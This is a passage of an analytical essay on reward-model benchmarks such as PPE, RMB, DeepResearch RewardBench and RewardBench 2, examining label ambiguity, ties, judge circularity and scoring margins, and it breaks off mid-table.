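Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B led the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024, but on PPE it is well behind Athene-RM-70B.

| Accuracy | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (%) | Athene-RM-70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 56.6 | 66.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54 | 77 |
| MATH | 63 | 79 |
| GPQA | 53 | 59 |
| MBPP-Plus | 59 | 68 |
| IFEval | 54 | 62 |
| Mean of the five checkable sets | 56 | 69 |

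Both halves favour Athene, by 10 points on the votes and 13 on the checkable answers. Only the two rank correlations, Spearman and Kendall, put Skywork ahead. Someone who knew just the two rankings of chatbots would have chosen the reward model that is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in all five test sets. (Four of the nine authors of the PPE paper also worked on Athene. They didn't write the labels, but they may have had a better idea than other developers of what Arena voters like.)

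A reward model can do well on one half of the benchmark and poorly on the other. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, whose training data targets answers that look good but contain errors, matches only 59.1% of the votes, slightly less than the length baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, at 59.8%. On the checkable answers, it averages 64%, second only to Athene-RM-70B among the reward models, while NaiveVerbosityModel gets 46%. On MBPP-Plus, NaiveVerbosityModel gets 31%, which means it picks the wrong answer in more than two-thirds of the pairs. Voters therefore favour extra length, or something that tends to come with it, even though it doesn't make an answer more correct.

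Frick and colleagues assume that an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. This is hard to dispute for mathematics or code, but less obvious for IFEval, which marks a dull reply correct if it meets the word limit and an excellent one incorrect if it slightly exceeds it.

### What leaving out ties hides

The 16,038 votes seem to include ties, which Frick and colleagues drop only when they compute accuracy. The paper doesn't give the number of ties, but the scores for individual languages allow an estimate. The data contains 568 German prompts, but every reward model's German score corresponds to a whole number of wins out of 350, which suggests that only 350 battles were scored. The same arithmetic gives 218 scored battles out of 338 for Korean and 217 out of 321 for Japanese. About 36% of the battles in these three languages don't count towards accuracy, presumably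 because the voter declared a tie.

If that share holds for the whole set, accuracy is based on roughly 10,000 votes, and the ensemble's 68.6% covers only the battles where the voter had a preference. If tied battles counted for half credit, its score would be about 62%.

Those ties are also some of the best evidence of ambiguity in the data. A user who declares a tie might find both answers equally good, equally useless, or impossible to compare. A good reward model should give the two answers similar scores in the first two cases, but pairwise accuracy on the remaining votes can't show whether it does. Of two reward models with the same accuracy, one might score tied answers almost equally, while the other could score one answer much higher because it has more headings. Training with the second model would push the policy towards headings that users don't care about.

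Removing ties doesn't remove all the ambiguity either. A tie means that one person had no preference, but people with firm preferences can still disagree. On the question about gold and silver necklaces, a reader who wants the long answer and one who wants the short answer would each pick a winner, and PPE would keep whichever vote it happened to sample.

Some of the judges' own verdicts are missing too. The reward models' Italian scores are all based on 86 battles, but the ensemble's Italian score of 71.25% must be 57 wins out of 80. The ensemble probably called the other six ties. If a similar share is missing overall, counting each missing battle as half a win would lower the ensemble's accuracy from 68.6% to about 67.3%, erasing most of its lead over Athene-RM-70B.

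### Scores since 2024

The figures below come from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, apart from those for DRM-Multi-8B, which Wang and colleagues published in September 2026.

| Reward model or judge | Human votes (%) | Checkable answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DRM-Multi-8B | 62.5 | 63.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 63.6 | 61.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 65.3 | 68.3 |
| J1-Llama-70B (generative) | 66.3 | 72.9 |
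| GPT-4o (judge) | 67.7 | 67.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.6 | 75.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3 | 83.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 79.8 | 87.2 |

Small differences between papers mean little, since the same model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, gets 62.5% on the checkable answers in one of these two papers and 60.7% in the other. The retrained Gemma model's 7-point gain on the votes is too large to dismiss as a difference between papers. It is also odd, because retraining raised the model's RewardBench score by only half a point. Cleaner training data alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because the smaller Skywork model's data was also cleaned and it stayed at about 62% on the votes.

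*Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) lists five generative reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that match between 57.1% and 63.8% of the votes, so some still do no better than choosing the longer answer. Since the original paper, the best score has risen by 18 points on the checkable answers and by 11 on the votes. One would expect such a gap if the votes contain more disagreement that no reward model can predict.

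The highest achievable score on the votes is unclear because each pair has only one vote, so there is no way to measure how often a second voter would agree. Scores above the ensemble's 68.6% are evidently possible. *DualEval* (2026), a paper on ranking language models, tests two reward models on 891 other Arena battles with a clear winner. The public model matches about 62% of those votes and the proprietary model about 75%. The proprietary model matches 87.5% on the 120 mathematics battles and 71.5% to 74.2% in the other categories, which suggests that votes are easier to predict when one answer is verifiably wrong.

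Scores of 77% to 80% are therefore possible, but there are reasons for caution. The PPE votes are public, and Skywork AI collected its training pairs from more than 40 public sources. The Llama and Qwen versions with 8 billion parameters were trained on the same 26 million pairs, yet the Llama version scores 6.7 points higher on the votes and 8.3 points higher on the checkable answers. The highest-scoring model is also the experimental one that lost almost 14 points on JudgeBench's knowledge questions when Wang removed the repeated letters. Frick and colleagues designed the vote half so that a new sample from Chatbot Arena can replace the old one. Testing the Skywork models on new votes would show how much of their lead remains.

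## RMB and DeepResearch RewardBench: preferences labelled by language models

RMB and DeepResearch RewardBench use language models to label preferences, so they can include tasks that a program can't grade, such as a summary or a reply to someone in distress. The model acting as judge scores each answer separately, and any two answers to the same prompt with different scores can form a preference pair, so twelve answers give up to 66 pairs. The labels are useful only to the extent that informed people would agree with the judge.

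### RMB's scenarios and scoring

Zhou and colleagues designed RMB on the principle that what makes an answer good depends on the situation. People want a summary to be short, for instance, but not necessarily a story. Of the 49 scenarios, 37 test helpfulness, in 12 tasks such as coding, translation and role-playing, and 12 test harmlessness, on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers dropped prompts that an older, small model answered well. Fourteen language models of varying strength answered the rest.

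To label the answers, GPT-4 Turbo first listed up to five key features that a good answer to each prompt should have. For a prompt about declining a wedding invitation, for example, these might include a warm tone and a clear refusal. It then scored each answer from 1 to 5 by how many of these features the answer had, with 1 for none, 3 for three, 5 for all five, and half points in between. A serious mistake could therefore lower an answer's score only slightly if no listed feature covers it.

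To avoid very easy pairs, Zhou and colleagues kept only those with a gap of less than 2.5 points. The same scores decided the winner in each best-of-N list. (The paper's text mentions over 18,000 pairs, but its tables add up to 17,131, along with 3,786 lists.)

When two answers are equally safe, the harmlessness label goes to the one with more useful guidance, so a bare refusal can lose to one that explains what the user could do instead. RewardBench's safety pairs mostly compare a refusal with a compliant answer, which is easier to label.

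### How often people agree with the labels

Three annotators judged 200 sampled pairs from RMB and RewardBench and could not declare ties. From a separate sample, Zhou and colleagues kept only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed and used them to test different ways of scoring.

| Comparison | Helpfulness (%) | Harmlessness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators and RMB's labels | 75.4 | 78.0 |
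| Annotators and RewardBench's labels | 74.8 | 89.1 |
| Annotators and one another | 70 | 86 |
| Unanimous annotators and GPT-4 Turbo, with key features | 84.7 | 97.6 |
| Unanimous annotators and GPT-4 Turbo, without key features | 76.0 | 85.6 |
| Unanimous annotators and Claude 3 Opus, with key features | 85.4 | 87.1 |

On helpfulness, GPT-4 Turbo's labels agree with an annotator slightly more often than two annotators agree with each other. But the labels differ from the annotators' choice on about 15% of the pairs where all three annotators agreed, and these mismatches are label noise rather than ambiguity. A reward model that always sided with the annotators would match only about 85% of the labels on such pairs. The highest pairwise helpfulness score on RMB, 83.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is close to that, so a higher score wouldn't necessarily mean closer agreement with people.

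The harmlessness figures are inconsistent. If annotators agree with one another 86% of the time, all three must agree on about 79% of the pairs. If the labels were right on 97.6% of those pairs, they would match annotators at least 84% of the time overall, but they matched only 78.0% of the time. The separate sample was probably easier, or the 86% includes RewardBench's simpler safety pairs. The choice of judge also matters more for harmlessness than for helpfulness. Claude 3 Opus did as well as GPT-4 Turbo on helpfulness but about 10 points worse on harmlessness, so a different judge would have produced noticeably different harmlessness labels.

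The annotators were not fully independent of the judge either. They saw GPT-4 Turbo's key features, along with five more from Claude 3 Opus, and picked the five they thought most important before choosing an answer. Their agreement shows that GPT-4 Turbo applied the features reasonably well, but it is weaker evidence that the features were the right ones. The annotators also appear to have made mistakes, since they matched only 72.4% of the labels in RewardBench's Chat Hard section, where most pairs have a defensible right answer.

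### Results on RMB

GPT-4o, used as a judge, has the best overall average, 73.8%. The leaders differ between the two halves of the benchmark.

| Model | Helpfulness, pairs (%) | Helpfulness, best-of-N (%) | Harmlessness, pairs (%) | Harmlessness, best-of-N (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (judge) | 81.5 | 63.9 | 81.4 | 68.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (judge) | 83.8 | 70.5 | 76.4 | 51.8 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 77.4 | 60.4 | 79.5 | 67.4 |
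| Eurus-RM-7B | 81.8 | 67.9 | 69.3 | 54.3 |

Scores fall by an average of 17.5 points from pairs to best-of-N lists, as one would expect when the winner has to beat several answers. (Two critic models from Skywork AI have identical harmlessness scores on pairs and lists, 61.4% for one and 57.8% for the other. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign of promise, but a copying error seems more likely.)

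Zhou and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness well. Among the ten best models overall, the two rankings have a correlation of −0.57, but much of this is probably a selection effect. A model can reach the top ten by doing well on both or very well on one, while models that do badly on both are excluded, which alone lowers the correlation. Across all 19 models in the table, the rank correlation is about +0.67.

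Performance also varies more between the harmlessness scenarios. On prompts about sex, some leading models exceed 70% and others fall below chance. All the leading models are weak on privacy and intellectual property. Some judge models gave neutral verdicts on harmful prompts because of their own safety rules, which lowers their scores even though they may be able to tell the answers apart.

### Scoring research reports

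Deep research agents search the web in many steps and write long reports with citations. Having experts compare thousands of these reports would be expensive. For *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) collected reports from 19 families of systems on tasks from two existing test sets and scored them with each test set's own method.

For tasks from DeepResearch Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes criteria for the task and scores both the report and a reference report on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. If $S$ is the weighted total, the final score out of 100 is

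$$100 \times \frac{S(\text{report})}{S(\text{report}) + S(\text{reference})}$$

A report scores 50 if it is as good as the reference, and most scores fall in a narrow range around that. For example, two reports on how the world's wealthiest governments invest score 55.3 and 48.0.

For ResearcherBench, people designed a weighted checklist for each question, partly from insights that a language model extracted from the literature and other sources. OpenAI's o3-mini checks whether a report covers each item, and the score is the weighted share of items covered.

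Liu and colleagues grouped reports on the same task into 160 pairs, 138 triplets and 33 quadruplets, with the highest-scoring report as the chosen one. They applied three filters:

- **Consistency:** at least three of the four DeepResearch Bench sub-scores had to follow the order of the overall scores. For ResearcherBench, a second judge, K2-Thinking, had to agree with o3-mini.
- **Length:** reports in a group could differ by no more than 10% after the removal of web addresses.
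- **Margin:** the highest and lowest scores could be no more than 10 points apart for DeepResearch Bench, or 30 for ResearcherBench, where one or two checklist items can change a score a great deal.

(An appendix mentions only the 10-point limit, but one of its examples has a gap of 22 points. Another example pairs a report of 6.2 kilobytes with one of 27, which the length filter should have removed unless web addresses account for most of the difference.)

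### What a maximum margin selects

The margin filter removes pairs in which one report is far better, but small gaps can arise in two ways. One report may be better for a reason that is hard to spot, or the two may be about equally good. In the second case the judge's random variation can decide the label. Suppose repeated scoring of the same report would give results with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the true gap between two reports, averaged over many scorings, is $d$. With bell-curve errors, one scoring of each puts them in the wrong order with probability

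$$\Phi\left(\frac{-d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an invented $\sigma$ of 4 points, the error rates are:

| True gap (points) | Labels in the wrong order (%) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 19 |
| 2 | 36 |
| 0 | 50 |

A maximum margin removes the pairs with the largest score differences, which have the most reliable labels. Liu and colleagues describe no minimum margin, so pairs with nearly equal scores, whose labels are the least reliable, may remain. The problem is greater in larger groups, because when four reports score within 10 points of one another, the average gap between adjacent scores is at most 3.3 points. The consistency filter helps, but the four sub-scores come from the same judge and can share its errors.

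RMB's data suggest that pairs with a small score gap are more often disputed. Zhou and colleagues had two other language models compare each pair ten times. The models' verdicts were more often split on pairs with a small gap, and people disagreed more on pairs with split verdicts. Annotators agreed 66% of the time when the more common verdict made up less than 70% of the models' verdicts, and 79% of the time when it made up more than 90%. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, describes the same problem with human labels, where people who must choose between two clips of similar quality decide by taste.

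DeepResearch RewardBench partly addresses this with a human check. Three annotators, each with a PhD or studying for one, ranked the reports independently. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. Liu and colleagues discarded the items that were still unresolved, because each report might have its own strengths.

Taken at face value, these figures mean that out of 100 candidate items, the annotators agreed on 63 at once, settled 22 by discussion and couldn't settle 15. Those 15 were ambiguous, and discarding them was reasonable. Of the 85 that remained, about one in four had needed discussion. Some of these were probably difficult items on which one annotator noticed something the others had missed, but on others somebody may have agreed without being persuaded.

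The annotators also worked from the scoring rubrics, whereas the reward models are given only the task and the reports. A shared rubric can make annotators agree on a pair that other readers would disagree about. In one ResearcherBench item, the question is whether reinforcement learning or distillation (training on a larger model's outputs) works better for small language models. The chosen report covers 10 of the 18 points on the checklist, mainly because it explains why distillation is better. The rejected report covers 6 but has experimental results and 32 distinct references, while the chosen one repeatedly cites the same two sources. All three judge models that Liu and colleagues examined preferred the rejected report, and many researchers might too.

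In another item, two reports on the Chinese film industry correctly give a film's takings as 154.46 *yi* yuan. A *yi* is 100 million, but two judge models read it as a billion and dismissed the figure in the chosen report as a fabrication. This item is difficult but not ambiguous, because anyone who knows the unit can see the mistake.

Liu and colleagues examined 52 wrong verdicts on 20 hard items. In 63.5% of them, the judge model had used criteria outside the rubric, much as in the first example. Gaps in knowledge, as in the second example, accounted for 7.7%. Most of the errors on these items therefore concern what a good report should contain, so they have more to do with ambiguity than with difficulty.

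### The circularity objection

If language models produce the labels, other language models may score well because they share the labelling models' biases. This objection applies to the main finding of DeepResearch RewardBench, that general models used as judges do much better than purpose-built reward models.

Liu and colleagues reply that neither of the two main labelling judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, is among the 19 models they tested. The only judge they also tested is GPT-4.1, which scored some ResearcherBench reports at an early stage. They add that people checked all the labels. They also say that purpose-built reward models, which they regard as unrelated to the judges, rank consistently across pairs, triplets and quadruplets.

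There are more connections than the reply acknowledges, as the table shows.

| Model | Known connection to the labels | Pairs (%) | Best of three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Scored some of the reports | 91.9 | 60.1 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Same family as K2-Thinking | 87.5 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.9 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | None | 81.3 | 84.8 |
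| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | None | 68.1 | 66.7 |

The two highest scores on pairs come from GPT-4.1 and a relative of K2-Thinking, as the objection would predict. But GPT-4.1 does worse than the Skywork model on triplets, and a model that scored well only because it shared the labelling models' preferences should do well on both. Qwen3 has no known connection to the labelling models and still beats the Skywork model by 13 points on pairs. Direct overlap with the labelling models therefore doesn't explain why LLM judges outscore purpose-built reward models, although preferences common to most large language models might.

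The other parts of the reply are weaker. The human check removed items where people completely disagreed with the judge, so the remaining labels agree with the judge partly because of this filtering. The same judges labelled every subset, so consistent rankings across subsets are weak evidence. Scoring the models against the annotators' first rankings, which they made independently, would be a more direct test.

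### When four judges label the same answers

Another way to test machine labels is to replace the judge and see which pairs change. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) did this for LegalRewardBench, which has 100 questions on criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Four language models answered each question from ten retrieved passages. In half the cases the researchers had removed the passage that supported the answer, so the right response was to abstain.

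The main judge, GPT-OSS-120B, recorded whether each response attempted an answer and, if so, whether it was faithful to the passages, correct and complete. The first of these on which two responses differ decides the pair. When the supporting passage is missing, only abstention counts. Three more judges labelled the same responses, and Franzone and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

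$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

| Label | Observed agreement (%) | Chance agreement (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the response attempts an answer | 99.9 | 50.1 | 0.998 |
| Faithfulness | 84.3 | 74.7 | 0.379 |
| Correctness | 94.2 | 74.7 | 0.771 |
| Completeness | 91.5 | 69.4 | 0.722 |

Kappa for faithfulness is low partly because the labels are lopsided. The judges called 86% of the answers fully supported, so they would often agree by chance. But they agreed much less about which answers were not fully supported, and the faithfulness pairs depend on those answers.

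When Franzone and colleagues rebuilt the 1,220 pairs from the independent labels, 91.7% kept their direction and 1.2% reversed. The rest presumably became ties. The overall rate is high largely because 957 of the pairs depend only on whether a response attempts an answer, and 99.8% of those kept their direction. By subtraction, about 164 of the other 263 pairs (62%) kept theirs. Agreement on faithfulness was weak, but only 169 pairs in the benchmark depend on it.

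The labels are therefore dependable mainly where the judgment is simple. Simple judgments can also make the test crude, since a reward model that always preferred an attempted answer to an abstention would win 610 of those 957 pairs. Agreement between language models also doesn't show that they are right about the law, and Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that no legal expert has validated the labels.

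### Rankings on disputed citations

Disagreement between judges can also change which model looks best. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 624 claims with cited sources, about 60% of which they had deliberately altered. Each model decided whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. Six judge models first labelled all 1,248 decisions, then a human reviewer checked them and settled the label for the 378 on which the judges disagreed.

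The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted citations that deserved acceptance with the share of deserving citations that the model accepted. A perfect score is 1.

| Model and question | All items | Disputed items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, relevance | 0.908 | 0.832 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, relevance | 0.700 | 0.420 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, support | 0.750 | 0.672 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, support | 0.671 | 0.780 |

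Claude Opus 4.6 leads on factual support over the full set, but GPT-5.4-mini leads on the disputed items. Some of this change in ranking could be chance, because only 115 of the support decisions were disputed and the models' confidence intervals overlap even on the full set. F1 also depends on how many citations are good. GPT-5.4-mini passes citations more readily than most of the models, so its F1 would be higher if more of the disputed citations were good.

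Circularity arises here too, because GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the six labelling judges. Over the full set, GPT-5-mini leads on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 leads on support. Leung and colleagues point to the disputed items as a check, since a person decided those labels. GPT-5-mini still leads on relevance for those items, which suggests its lead does not depend on its own labels, but Claude Opus 4.6 no longer leads on support.

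No labelling judge reliably matched the reviewer on the disputed items. Agreement ranged from 38% to 85% on relevance and from 43% to 67% on support. Many of the relevance disputes came from the wording of the instructions. One claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as infinite. The textbook is clearly about the right topic, but it contradicts the claim, and judges of relevance must also consider whether the source provides "supporting information". A judge could therefore reasonably label it relevant or irrelevant. Leung and colleagues suggest separating the relevance and support questions more sharply, which would make such items less ambiguous without changing the claims or sources.

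## RewardBench 2: one right answer in four, and questions with many right answers

RMB and DeepResearch RewardBench base their labels on a judge model's judgments of answer quality. RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in June 2025, mostly relies on answers that are right or wrong. It has 1,865 items in six domains. In five domains, each item has one right answer and three wrong ones. In the sixth, called Ties, a question can have many right answers. The benchmark appeared at ICLR 2026, and the conference website lists it as *RewardEval*.

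### New prompts and twenty sources of answers

About 70% of the prompts are real questions that people asked a chatbot. They come from unreleased conversations collected by WildChat, the project that supplied most of RMB's prompts. Many earlier benchmarks reuse prompts from well-known tests of language models. A reward model trained on those prompts may do well on both the benchmark and the test, which makes the benchmark look like a better predictor than it is. Malik and colleagues therefore compared their prompts with twenty widely used tests and made sure that none overlapped. They began with about 3,000 good prompts and used manual and automated checks to narrow these to the final set.

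| Domain | Items | What is wrong with the rejected answers | Main check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | False statements, often deep in the text | Two judge models have to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program tests the rule |
| Mathematics | 183 | Wrong result | Majority vote among models, then a person reads every item |
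| Safety | 450 | They comply where they should refuse | GPT-4o with written criteria, then a person reads every item |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | People checked the method, not each item |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong, next to one or more right answers | People wrote and checked the items with help from AI models |

Twenty language models wrote most of the answers, and the researchers chose different models for each domain. They used strong models for precise instructions because the task is hard. For safety, they needed some unsafe answers, but recent models refuse most harmful requests. They therefore added older and smaller models and an uncensored one, and used simple jailbreaks to get more unsafe answers.

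### Reward models favour their relatives

Another reason to use many models is to limit bias. Judge models are known to favour text they wrote themselves, and Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models have a similar bias. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, called its base model. The researchers collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models, then had reward models rank the eight answers to each prompt. The base models came from Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, and Tulu 3, a family that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1.

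Every reward model scored the same answers, so the quality of the answers can't explain a difference between reward models. If the Tulu-based ones rank Tulu's answer third on average and the Qwen-based ones rank it fourth, the bias is one place. A high rank alone wouldn't show bias, since Tulu's answers might be better. Malik and colleagues found a slight but statistically significant bias towards the base model's answers in all three families. Training data also affected the rankings. Reward models trained on the Tulu preference data, which includes answers from a Tulu model, ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on Skywork's data did. The bias towards the base model's answers remained when the researchers looked at each training set separately.

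A benchmark whose right answers all came from Llama would therefore give Llama-based reward models an unfair advantage. Mixing answers from different models reduces this risk but may not remove it, since Llama 3.1 70B Instruct wrote answers for all five of the one-in-four domains. According to the leaderboard's documentation on Hugging Face, the dataset records which model wrote each answer, so anyone can check whether a reward model wins more often when a related model wrote the right answer.

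### Keeping disputed answers out

Malik and colleagues used a different method in each domain to avoid items on which informed people might disagree.

For its factual questions, RewardBench 2 uses ordinary answers and answers from models that were told to slip in subtle errors. One rejected answer, to a prompt about the differences between Test and one-day cricket, describes a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. The researchers grouped one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the most accurate of the four. They discarded the item if Claude didn't pick the answer GPT-4o had labeled accurate, which removed about 30% of the items.

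The filter improves the labels less when the two judges make the same mistakes. Suppose GPT-4o has approved the wrong answer in 10 of 100 items, and 70 items survive the filter. If Claude picks at random on those ten, two or three of them survive, and about 4% of the final labels are wrong. If Claude makes the same mistake as GPT-4o on five of the ten and picks at random on the rest, about six survive, and 9% of the final labels are wrong, compared with 10% before filtering. The filter also removes every question the judges disagree on, whether it has two defensible answers or one clear answer that one judge got wrong.

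Claude's own score suggests that its verdicts are not very stable. Factual items were kept only if Claude picked the right answer, yet it scores only 73.3% on Factuality. The scoring procedure was probably different from the filtering procedure. Malik and colleagues tested judge models both by having them pick the best of four answers and by having them rate each answer separately from 1 to 10, and reported the better result. Claude's 75.0% in mathematics doesn't match a whole number of wins on 183 items, so its reported scores seem to come from separate ratings. When several answers tie for the top rating, the judge gets a half, a third or a quarter of a point, which probably explains some of the missing 27 points. Even so, a label that depends on one judge's verdict might have been different under another prompt.

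The wrong answers in this domain are also not equally hard to spot. When the researchers tried different mixtures, reward models found mistakes that language models had made unprompted harder than the ones they had made on request. There weren't enough natural mistakes to fill the domain, so it has both kinds. (An appendix counts 213 natural items and 269 prompted ones, which is seven more than the paper's total for Factuality.)

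Precise instructions raise a different problem, because an answer has to be good and also follow a rule. One prompt asks for the root meaning of "politics" and adds that every sentence should end with an emoji. If a strong model writes a clear explanation without the emojis and a weak model writes a clumsy one with them, people could reasonably prefer either. Malik and colleagues avoided this conflict by taking all four answers from the same model, so that the explanations are about equally good and the right answer is the one that follows the rule. They also checked by hand that following the rule hadn't made the right answer worse, and removed rules that nearly always make answers worse, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. This answers much of the objection to IFEval, where an excellent reply loses to a dull one because it is slightly too long. As a side effect,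 a reward model can't raise its score here by favouring its base model's answers, since no item has answers from two models.

RewardBench 2 takes its Safety criteria from CoCoNot, an earlier dataset on when a language model should decline a request, which also covers cases that have little to do with harm. It leaves out entire categories where developers still disagree about the right response: subjective matters, requests that a text model can't carry out, underspecified questions, and requests that treat the model as a person.

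People would probably still disagree about some of the right answers. In the paper's example, a user wants a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the right answer is a refusal that mentions infections and scarring. Other readers might prefer a guide with a serious section on hygiene. According to the paper, every item in the domain has one full or partial refusal and three answers that comply. A reward model that always scored refusals higher would do very well on these items, but it would fail on the 250 prompts in the first RewardBench that only sound harmful.

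Mathematics answers depended least on taste but needed the most checking. Eight models each wrote five answers to each problem, and the most common result became the reference. Llama 3.1 8B then graded the answers against it. Because the most common result can be wrong and Llama also made grading mistakes, a person then checked every item.

Focus has no check on individual items. A language model rewrote each prompt slightly, and the answers to the rewritten prompts became the wrong answers, much as in LLMBar. In the paper's example, the original prompt is a request for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The rejected answers discuss the bomb's effects on postwar relations, the environment and public opinion in the United States. If a rewrite barely changed the question, its answer might be as good as the chosen one. But this seems to be rare, because the best reward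 model misses only 8 of the 495 items. If two answers were equally good, the model would pick the chosen one about half the time, so 8 misses suggest at most roughly 16 such items, or 3%.

### Scoring a question with many right answers

"Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. An ordinary benchmark item would have to pick one colour as the chosen answer, and it could include no other colour of the rainbow among the rejected ones. The Ties domain offers several right answers together and tests two things. Every right answer has to outscore every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong has to be larger than the spread among the right answers. Let $C$ be the right answers to a prompt and $W$ the wrong ones. The natural way to write the two tests is

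$$\text{Order:}\quad \min_{c \in C} r(x,c) > \max_{w \in W} r(x,w)$$

$$\text{Margin:}\quad \min_{c \in C} r(x,c) - \max_{w \in W} r(x,w) \;>\; \max_{c \in C} r(x,c) - \min_{c \in C} r(x,c)$$

Two invented reward models, here called Even and Choosy, might score five of the answers like this:

| Answer | Even | Choosy |
|---|---|---|
| Red (right) | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| Green (right) | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Indigo (right) | 3.6 | 2.5 |
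| Pink (wrong) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Brown (wrong) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Lowest right minus highest wrong | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Highest right minus lowest right | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Both pass the order test and have 100% pairwise accuracy on the six pairs of a right and a wrong colour. Only Even passes the margin test. Under the Bradley-Terry model, Choosy's scores give red a 97% chance of being preferred to indigo, but indigo only a 73% chance of being preferred to pink. A policy trained with Choosy would get a larger reward for changing "indigo" to "red" than for changing "pink" to "indigo", so it would probably end up giving the same colour every time. Malik and colleagues included the margin test because the pressure towards correct answers should be stronger than the pressure to drop all but one of them.

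The domain's score is a weighted combination of the two tests. Neither the paper nor the leaderboard's documentation states the weights, and they can decide which reward model wins. Write $A$ for the share of prompts that pass the order test, $M$ for the share that pass the margin test, and $\lambda$ for the weight on order:

$$\text{Ties score} = \lambda A + (1-\lambda) M$$

On the rainbow question alone, Even gets 1 and Choosy gets $\lambda$. Now suppose that each of them scores 100 such questions.

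| | Pass order | Pass margin | Score if λ = 0.5 | Score if λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 80 | 70 | 75 | 78 |
| Choosy | 90 | 50 | 70 | 82 |

Even scores higher as long as $\lambda$ is below two-thirds. A published Ties score also doesn't show which test a reward model failed, because a low score could come from ranking pink above indigo or from scoring red far above the other correct colors.

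The margin test uses the size of the score gaps, as the Brier score and log loss do, but multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the result, because both sides of the inequality grow by the same factor. The test is also very hard to pass. Suppose the scores of seven right answers and seven wrong ones follow two bell curves of equal width. A reward model then needs a pairwise accuracy of roughly 97% to pass the order test about half the time, and about 99.99% to pass the margin test as often, because the gap has to exceed the spread among seven scores, which is already wide. The spread tends to grow with the number of right answers, and this alone makes a prompt with more of them harder.

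The margin test is fair only if the correct answers are equally good. Malik and colleagues count indigo among the rainbow's seven colours, but many modern lists leave it out, so a reward model that scores indigo a little lower than red may be reflecting a real doubt. Ties also covers only one sort of ambiguity, where nobody minds which correct answer is given, such as "red" or "green". It has no questions like the one about gold and silver necklaces, where the people who compared the two replies had a preference and disagreed about it.

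### Results by domain

The table in the paper lists 21 leading models. The next one has five of them, including three general or specialised judge models.

| Model | Factuality (%) | Precise instructions (%) | Mathematics (%) | Safety (%) | Focus (%) | Ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B (judge) | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
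| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (judge) | 73.3 | 54.4 | 75.0 | 90.3 | 92.1 | 67.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.2 | 92.2 | 96.6 | 67.4 |

Precise instructions are the hardest domain. Fourteen of the 21 models score below 50%, and random guessing would score 25%. Ambiguity can't explain much of the difficulty, because a program set the labels and all the answers in an item come from one model. A reward model that produces a score in one pass has no obvious way to count sentences or check for a forbidden letter.

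In mathematics the two Gemini models lead, with 89.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other general judges in the paper's table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, get about 75%, less than the 77.6% of the best Skywork reward model. On Focus, Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 80.5%, while a Skywork reward model with only 4 billion parameters gets 96.6%. It would be surprising if the small model understood questions better than Gemini does, and the training data offers another explanation. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models of their own, so that they could change one ingredient at a time. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu model, they got these results:

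| Training data | Factuality (%) | Safety (%) | Focus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu preferences | 74.3 | 81.1 | 71.3 |
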